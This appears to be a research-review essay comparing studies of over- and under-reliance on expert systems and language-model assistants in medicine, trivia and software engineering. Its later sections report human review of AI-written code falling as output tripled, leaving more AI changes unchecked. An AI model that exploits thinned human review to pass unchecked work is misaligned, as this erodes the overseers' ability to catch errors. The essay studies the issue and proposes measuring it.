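Woods expected in 1985 that a person and a machine together would probably do no better than the machine alone. So far, the trials that scored both support him. Physicians using the model scored lower than the model alone in the trials by Goh and colleagues and Bentegeac and colleagues, and their scores did not differ significantly from the model's in the trial by Everett and colleagues. Woods worried mainly that people would fail to reject wrong answers, but in the kidney trial the larger loss came from rejecting correct ones.

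Language models, as well as users, can check an assistant's work. Wu and colleagues had language models review or combine each other's plans. This often improved the plans when the final reviewer was a strong model, and review by a different company's model generally worked better than self-review. But a weak model could make a good plan worse, as a weak human reviewer can.

### Rare errors and incomplete information

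An average score counts every mistake equally, even if some cost more than others. Suppose that rejecting right advice about a book's edition typically costs the bookseller £5. Accepting wrong advice usually costs £5 too, but one time in ten she sells a rare first edition for a few pounds and loses £300, so the average loss is £34.50. With the second assistant, she would lose about £48 per 100 books by rejecting right advice (9.5 × £5) and about £83 by accepting wrong advice (2.4 × £34.50). Over-reliance would cost her more in total, although it is much less common. In this example, that is true whenever the average wrong acceptance costs more than about four times as much as the average wrong rejection.

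Wu and colleagues found that following a language-model system's medical plan exactly could cause severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. An error counted only if three experts agreed it was severe. The rates apply to a chosen set of cases, not to patients in general, and the automatic grader sometimes counted an action as missing when the plan implied it without stating it.

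More than 80% of these severe errors were omissions, such as failing to order a crucial test. To catch an omission, a physician has to form their own view of what the patient needs, rather than just reject bad recommendations. But a physician who ignores the assistant's advice to order a crucial test makes the same kind of error, so the severe errors don't simply favour the physician's judgement over the machine's. Doing nothing at all carried a potential for severe harm in 37% of cases.

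Everett and colleagues found that AI reduced the number of particularly low scores, a benefit that an average can hide. AI may therefore have prevented some of the physicians' worst work. Graders scored reasoning and next steps, not harm to patients, so this is only indirect evidence that patients would be safer.

The other weakness of these trials is that the facts of each case had already been collected. Goh and colleagues warned against using their result to justify diagnosis without physicians, because clinicians had selected and summarised the information. A physician with a real patient has to decide what to ask, notice doubtful answers and choose what to examine. If the bookseller's second assistant falls from 95% to 50% accuracy when a photograph omits the title page, and a fifth of photographs do, its overall accuracy is only 86%, whereas the bookseller can look at the book to find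 what the photograph leaves out.

Wu and colleagues made 1,000 variants of their cases by changing details in ways that specialists said should not affect the recommendations. Every model did worse on the variants. A model's score on one carefully written version of a case therefore probably overstates how well it would do with a busy physician's notes.

### Under-reliance in working clinics

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in Kenya that tested an assistant with patients whose information had not been edited for a study. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care, to work with or without a language model built into their medical records. The model worked more like a critic than an oracle, reading the officers' notes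 and raising a red alert when it classified something as wrong or harmful.

An earlier study of the same tool, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), which OpenAI staff co-wrote, covered 39,849 visits. Independent physicians found 16% fewer diagnostic errors when clinicians had access to the tool.

In the randomised trial, treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose officers had the assistant and 2.0% of those whose officers didn't. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the assistant, but this could be due to chance (95% confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher). Failures were so rare that even a very good assistant could have prevented only a few per hundred patients. However, experts rated diagnoses, treatment plans and notes more highly when officers had the assistant.

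The experts also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of them, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4%. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts thought the officers' decisions about the advice were unjustified in 72% of cases.

This suggests a lot of under-reliance, although the officers had seen the patients and the experts reviewed the cases afterwards. An officer might have known that a patient could not return for a test. The trial can't show whether following more of the advice would have reduced treatment failures.

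Health workers are not always so reluctant. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* describes two Nigerian clinics where staff drafted a care plan, received a language model's feedback and could then revise it. They changed their prescribing for more than half of the patients. This shows that people will act on an assistant's advice, but it doesn't show whether they choose well, because a changed prescription isn't necessarily a better one.

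### What the older trial predicts, and what physicians can still add

Friedman and colleagues found that advice from diagnostic programs improved physicians' diagnoses on average, and the same is true of language-model assistants, at least for written cases. The size of the improvement doesn't carry over, because their 6-point gain came from particular programs and included any benefit of looking at a case a second time. Gains from language models range from about 2 points to nearly 30, depending on the model, the cases, how physicians received the advice and what resources they could use without it.

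The cause is only broadly similar in the two periods. In both, physicians could benefit by learning of a diagnosis they had not considered. But for each correct diagnosis they gained, physicians lost many more in the 1999 trial than in the kidney trial, so the main obstacle may have shifted from abandoning correct answers to never adopting correct suggestions. Differences in the cases and in the kinds of list physicians made could also explain some of this shift.

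Miller and Masarie's remedy of giving the physician control has had mixed results. Physicians had plenty of control over the ordinary chatbot but gained little from using it. They gained more when the system received the complete case and presented a full analysis, which is closer to the oracle that Miller and Masarie wanted to abandon. But Everett and colleagues' system also invited discussion and compared its reasoning with the physician's, so its success doesn't show that physicians should accept verdicts without discussion.

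A physician is most likely to improve on a stronger assistant when they have information it lacks, such as an examination finding that never reached the record or a patient's remark that casts doubt on a recorded fact. Such information is a sensible reason to overrule the assistant, while a general feeling that the diagnosis is wrong is a weaker one. It would be better to give the assistant the missing fact and see whether its answer changes.

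This would make gathering information a large part of the physician's job. Woods criticised a similar role in 1985, but he objected to people collecting facts on a machine's instructions. A physician who decides what to look for, and recognises when the assistant has too little information, is still doing much of the diagnosis.

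## What the cases share, where they differ, and the arguments for and against carrying the lessons over

Of the six pairs of studies compared so far, the diagnostic trials match best. Friedman and colleagues in 1999 and Goh and colleagues in 2024 both gave physicians hard written cases and a program that made its own mistakes. The gains were 6 points with expert systems and 2 points with GPT-4, but comparing them means little because the two trials scored different things and only the newer one had a separate group without the program.

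The other pairs differ even more.

| Older study; newer study | Users | Bad advice in the older study | Bad advice in the newer study |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fault-finding program; coding assistant | Technicians; software engineers | Faults the program could not handle | None in the task |
| Route planner; ChatGPT diagnoses | Pilots; physicians | The program's own, in a case chosen for it | Planted by researchers |
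| Inference program; GPT-4 for consultants | Non-experts; consultants | Conclusions from incomplete data | GPT-4's own, in a case designed to make it fail |
| Incorrect expert-system advice; "Theta" | 71 participants; 308 US adults | Incorrect advice shown to everyone | Reasons a model wrote for wrong answers |
| Blood-bank critic; AI second opinion | Technologists; physicians | One case beyond the program's knowledge | The model's own |
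| ILIAD and QMR; GPT-4 chatbot | Physicians and students; physicians | The programs' own | The model's own |

Who starts the exchange also varies among both the older and the newer systems. The fault-finding program told the technician what to do, but ILIAD and QMR needed the physician to enter findings first. The Trio engineers could ask their assistant whatever they liked, while the people who saw Theta's answers couldn't ask it anything.

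The share of bad advice ranged from none in the Trio task to about one in eight in the dermatology study and half in the Theta experiment. Most of the newer experiments lasted about an hour, and a wrong answer usually had little or no consequence for the participant. The main exception is the Kenyan trial, which involved real patients.

### Why no pair isolates the language model

None of the six pairs comes close to isolating the effect of the technology, because the technology, the task and the users nearly always change together. Suppose that experienced beekeepers accept 30% of the wrong advice they get from a rule-based program, and that new beekeepers accept 60% of the wrong advice they get from a chatbot. The chatbot may be twice as persuasive, or new beekeepers may accept 60% of wrong advice from any source. To find out, researchers would have to give both programs to both groups,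 with the same hives and the same errors in the advice.

The cases also come from different periods. Most people who use an assistant today have spent years using search engines and spelling checkers, unlike a technician in 1987. Repeating the 1987 study today, even with the original program, might therefore give a different result.

Differences between the studies are a bigger problem for some conclusions than for others. People have accepted wrong advice from a route planner, a rule-based adviser and a chatbot, on flight plans, trivia and diagnoses, so the effect probably doesn't depend on any one of those settings. The results on critiquing disagree, and any of the differences between the studies could be responsible.

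The studies agree on the direction of the effect partly because of how they were designed, though. Layton, Dell'Acqua, Kim and Qazi and their colleagues all arranged for people to receive bad advice, which is where the effect was most likely to appear, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it first seems.

### The argument that the lessons apply more strongly now

Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, starts from a 1983 paper by Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out that automating a job can make the remaining human part harder. People have to oversee a complicated system and step in when it fails, while the skills they need fade from disuse. Endsley argues that these problems remain as long as people have to correct the machine, however it works.

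The route planner followed explicit calculations and GPT-4 did not, but both left a person to catch the error, and both times some people missed it. This shows that the old problems persist, but not that they are now worse.

Endsley describes what she calls the automation conundrum. The more reliable automation is, and the more of the job it does, the less likely its overseers are to notice critical information and be able to take over. An anonymous expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, makes a similar point about generative AI, saying that people gradually stop being suspicious of it because it is "nearly accurate".

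Much of Endsley's evidence comes from flying and driving. In a survey of Tesla drivers, 46% believed that the car's autopilot improved their awareness of the situation, while 45% reported more complacency. A driver has to watch the road continuously, whereas a physician reads a diagnosis and makes a decision, so their attention may not lapse in the same way. The experiments by Jones and colleagues are closer to ordinary use of an assistant, and in them a good record made people more accepting, provided they got feedback. But sensible people would respond the same way, and the experiments don't show whether the extra acceptance did more harm than good.

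*Ironies of Generative AI* (Simkute, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2024) adds that people who used to produce work now spend more of their time evaluating it. This is hard because someone who didn't write a piece of code has less idea where a bug is likely to be. In one study the paper reviews, programmers with GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, failed to finish their tasks more often than programmers with ordinary autocomplete, and those who did finish were no faster.

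The Trio trial supports this step, since the engineers who coded by hand did better on debugging questions. The blood-bank study is also consistent with it, because technologists made more errors when the computer did routine steps for them. But the Copilot studies describe tools from 2024 or earlier. Simkute and colleagues concluded from them that generative AI makes easy tasks easier and hard tasks harder, but it may no longer make hard tasks harder. They acknowledge that the shift towards evaluation is relative, because writing a good prompt is also a kind of production.

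Assistants are new in that they cover almost every field. An expert system covered one subject, and its users were often professionals in it. Someone with no training in tax, medicine or using the assistant can now ask it about both a tax form and a rash. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that this versatility can create an illusion of universal competence, which hides how uneven the assistant's abilities are.

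This is a plausible reason to expect more over-reliance, but the cases hardly test it. Most of the newer studies gave professionals work in their own field. The Theta experiment is an exception, and the mammogram study included inexperienced radiologists, but neither compared the same people inside and outside their expertise, which is what the argument is about.

The claim about training looks weaker. Even after a course on language models, the physicians in the trial by Qazi and colleagues did worse when the advice contained errors, and an overview of prompting may have hurt the consultants' performance. Untrained users might do worse still, but the training researchers have tried so far has given little protection.

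Ibrahim and colleagues also consider the objection that over-reliance may be neither common nor harmful in practice, because there is little evidence of either. They reply that evidence is scarce partly because researchers lack good ways to measure reliance on assistants, and that waiting for proof would be unwise because some harms, such as lost skills, build up slowly. This is a good reason to measure over-reliance, but without good measurements, nobody can say whether the average assistant user is more over-reliant than the average expert-system user was.

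So this argument is strongest as a claim about scale, because many more people now face the old problems, on many more subjects. It is much less certain that each person is more likely to accept a given wrong answer than Dijkstra's participants were in 1999.

### The argument that the differences undercut them

Feigh, a human-factors researcher at Georgia Tech, concludes in *Human-Autonomy Teaming with Generative AI* (2025) that work with generative AI is different enough to need its own field of research. Generative AI can take on a far wider range of tasks, adapt to a person's strengths and preferences, and communicate in ways that older measures of teamwork were not designed to assess. But Feigh also lists much that stays the same, including the need for people to understand what the machine is doing and why. Her position supports developing new measures more than discarding the old findings.

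A stronger form of the argument combines three differences: assistants are more often right, users can question and steer them, and users choose when to consult them.

Findings about wrong advice apply to fewer decisions as advice becomes more accurate. In the kidney trial, participants kept a wrong answer despite correct advice far more often than they gave up a correct answer because of wrong advice. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) notes that researchers have neglected under-reliance, although it can be as harmful as over-reliance. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, an opinion article that mostly urges designers to learn from aviation, concedes that human oversight doesn't always improve the outcome, because machines can be more accurate than people at some diagnostic and predictive tasks.

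This seriously challenges the older emphasis on over-reliance, as the joint-accuracy example in the previous section shows. But it doesn't make the older findings false, because accepting a rare wrong answer can still do more harm than missing several corrections.

Users can question an assistant, which should be an advantage over a program that controlled the dialogue. UXmatters' *Beyond the Algorithm* (2025) argues that generative AI requires active engagement, because people have to experiment and refine its output to get useful results. That may have been true of many tasks when models were weaker. But the Trio engineers who delegated the whole task finished fastest, so they evidently didn't need to engage much with the assistant.

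Evidence on longer conversations is mixed. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites research in which a conversation led to more appropriate reliance than a fixed explanation did, but also research in which it led people to rely on an AI that was wrong. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites another finding by Kim and colleagues, that explanations and sources can make people less willing to ask follow-up questions. An assistant that answers thoroughly the first time may therefore discourage the follow-up questions that give it an advantage over older programs.

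Questions can still help if they are designed for that purpose. *Is That Clear?* also cites work in which people got better at spotting flawed claims when questions prompted them to reason about an answer. So conversation gives designers an option that MYCIN's builders didn't have, but it doesn't protect people by itself.

### A tournament in which people chose when to use AI

The best evidence for the third difference comes from a trivia tournament described in *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026). The 23 experienced players formed nine teams and played 24 matches. Each team drafted two AI agents from a pool of 16. The agents used models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and their accuracy on the tournament's questions ranged from 30 to 80%.

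The game had two kinds of question, which called for two kinds of decision:

- **Tossups:** Any player or agent could buzz in and answer at once. An early wrong answer cost points, so a team could mute an agent it didn't trust. The team had to decide before it knew what the agent would say.
- **Bonuses:** The human players agreed on an answer, then saw both agents' answers with explanations and confidence scores, and gave a final answer.

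One agent lost its team's trust when it buzzed in with "Willy Wonka" at 90% confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and the team immediately asked to mute the agent.

Eight of the nine teams earned more points by muting agents than they would have by leaving them active, and together the teams captured 79% of the gain possible with perfect foresight. But in 73% of cases, they muted an agent later than they should have, sometimes after it had already lost them points.

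Gor and colleagues report that, on bonuses, teams failed to use correct suggestions in 3.9% of opportunities and were misled by wrong ones in 1.7%. People and agents together did better than either alone. The share of wrong answers fell from 28% to 18% over the bonus rounds. In 5.5% of cases, a team reached a right answer that neither its players nor its agents had started with, which can't happen if a person only accepts or rejects advice.

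The one clear weakness was that teams passed up a correct suggestion 64.5% of the time when their first answer was wrong and one of their two agents agreed with it. Here, a second agent could give people a reason to keep their mistake, even though it might also be a useful check.

These results count against the idea that people are generally unable to judge when to rely on a machine. But the conditions were unusually favourable. The organisers wrote questions that suited different strengths in people and machines, so each could help the other. The players were experts who cared about winning and often found out quickly whether an agent was right. By contrast, an employee who gets a plausible but wrong market analysis from an assistant may never discover the error.

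### What assigned use can say about chosen use

The builders of early diagnostic programs had trouble getting physicians to use them at all, which Miller and Masarie blamed partly on the programs' design. Language-model assistants are already widely used. OpenAI cited 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, and most of them presumably decide for themselves what to ask. But in most of the experiments described so far, researchers decided which questions people faced and when advice appeared.

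Choosing when to consult an assistant can change the result even if people respond to each answer in the same way. Suppose someone has 100 words to spell. Without help, she correctly spells 57 of the 60 words she feels sure of and 16 of the 40 she feels unsure of. An assistant would get 90% right in both groups, and she accepts whatever it suggests.

| | Researchers show her advice on all 100 words | She asks only about the 40 she is unsure of |
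| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong answers the assistant corrects | 24.3 | 21.6 |
| Right answers the assistant spoils | 7.3 | 1.6 |
| Right answers in total | 90 | 93 |

She keeps most of the benefit of the advice and avoids most of the harm by choosing when to ask for it. If an experiment gave her advice on every word, the advice would spoil more than four times as many of her answers as it would in ordinary use.

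This depends on her knowing when she is likely to be wrong. If her feeling of doubt had nothing to do with her accuracy, she would in effect be asking about a random 40 words. She would then get only about 80 right in total, and would do better to ask about all of them. Bo and colleagues found that people's confidence could rise more after a wrong decision about advice than after a right one, so real doubt is probably somewhere between these extremes. (The numbers in the example are invented.)

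People seem to be selective about when they use AI. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants asked for AI advice much less often when money depended on their answers. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), people could choose among AI advisers or decline to use one. They declined 12% of the time when the AI would give advice, 27% when it would draft something, and 38% when it would act for them. The advice and action choices involved the same six tasks, so the tasks can't explain the difference between 12% and 38%.

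Ordinary use could also be riskier than an experiment, because the people who choose to consult an assistant most may be those who trust it most. Random assignment includes sceptics who would never have opened it themselves.

Over-reliance can also depend on when an experiment shows participants the advice. Bo and colleagues warn that showing advice together with the question gives participants less reason to engage with it, which can artificially raise over-reliance. They had people answer alone first. But someone at home may well ask the assistant before thinking about the problem, so showing the advice with the question may be more realistic for that person.

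Laboratory studies are therefore most useful for showing how people respond to an answer they are given. They are much less useful for estimating how often people are misled in daily life, which also depends on what people ask and when. Records of real conversations would help, but *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) notes that such data are scarce, particularly for personal questions. It adds that most research on reliance uses tasks with checkable answers. A question such as whether to leave a partner has no checkable answer, so researchers can't count over-reliance in the usual way. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest asking instead whether people achieved what they wanted, though that could take years to find out and would depend on much besides the advice.

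### When nobody looks at each step

Employees don't always choose freely whether to rely on AI assistants, and they increasingly give them whole jobs rather than questions. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling engineers' output with AI within a year, measured by merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code, which colleagues normally review before the company merges it.

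The team analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. Developers mainly used the commercial coding tools Cursor and Claude Code. By the end, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI, and the average active developer produced 44.3 a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025.

AI probably caused much of this 2.09-fold increase, but it is hard to say how much. Developers chose when to start using the tools and how heavily to use them, and those who started early were already more productive. He and colleagues therefore compared each developer with their own earlier output and with colleagues in the same months. Their main estimate was a 1.46-fold increase. Methods that compared adopters only with developers who had not yet adopted AI gave smaller and less certain estimates.

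Changes that added features rose 2.1-fold per developer and bug fixes rose 2.6-fold, so the extra work was not mainly routine. This is in some tension with the 2024 claim that generative AI helps mostly with easy tasks. But these categories are based on the changes' titles and labels, and AI tools write many of the titles.

Code review changed even more than output.

| | Before | By April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
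| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of pull requests more than tripled, while the number of reviewers grew by only half. If the percentages and the totals start from the same months, there were later about 310 pull requests for every 100 in early 2025, and the number that no person reviewed had risen from about 11 to about 99. The number with a human comment also rose, from 39 to about 65, so people had not stopped reviewing carefully. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but approved about twice as many without comment.

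Having too much to read is more likely to be the main cause than misplaced trust in AI. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same developer in the same month and found that those labelled as AI-written were no less likely than the others to get a human review. Simkute and colleagues describe an older parallel in stock exchanges, where traders who moved from making trades to monitoring them could not keep up, watched in less detail, and missed more.

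*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar pattern in a larger set of code changes. People reviewed AI-assisted pull requests less often than other ones, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a relatively small number of prolific contributors accounted for it. Among those the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, and later fell below 30%.

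It is less clear whether the code got worse. At the company He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is reassuring about sudden failures, but these measures miss many defects, including those nobody has found yet, and code that is hard to maintain may not cause trouble for years. The company also had generous AI budgets and many new projects, so other companies may see smaller gains.

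### Why single-answer studies are a poor guide to delegated work

The pilots, the auditors and the people who saw Theta's answers were each given a specific piece of advice, so researchers could check whether they accepted it. When people delegate work to an assistant, it may make dozens of decisions before anyone looks, and a person may approve the result without knowing about most of those decisions. Woods's 1985 example of an engineer who inherits a nearly finished circuit is closer to this situation than most later experiments are.

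Errors also accumulate over a long job. An assistant that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 20 steps without a mistake only about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰), if mistakes are independent and it never corrects them. A test of single answers would measure only the 99%. The assistant can do better than 82% if it checks its own work, or worse if it builds on an early misunderstanding.

The share of errors that people catch in delegated work is the product of two rates:

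share of errors caught = share of work reviewed × share of errors caught in reviewed work

Single-answer studies measure only the second rate. Suppose that reviewers catch half of the errors in the changes they review, and that one change in 20 has an error. With the review rates and volumes above, about 2.8 errors would get past people for every 100 changes in early 2025. By April 2026, when the same company was producing about 310 changes, the figure would be about 10.2. Reviewers would be exactly as vigilant as before, and an experiment on their vigilance would find nothing wrong. (The error rates are invented, and automated reviewers would catch some of the mistakes that people missed.)

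Most of the older remedies also assume that a person is present. Answering first, comparing alternatives and reading a critique all take time, and doing them for every step would remove the reason to delegate. Instead, He and colleagues recommend that companies plan how much reviewing their staff can do, set targets for the depth of review as well as its coverage, and decide in advance which changes can go through without human review. Rationing attention this way will work only if the company can tell which changes are risky, but the people who best understand the code may be reading less and less of it.

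*The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* describes how airlines routinely inject faults into flight simulators so that pilots practise diagnosing problems as well as flying by hand. A software company could similarly plant known bugs in a random sample of the changes it delegates to an assistant, using an isolated copy of its system, and count how many people find. Planted bugs may be easier to spot than the assistant's own, but the count would reflect both the changes people don't check and the errors they miss in those they do.
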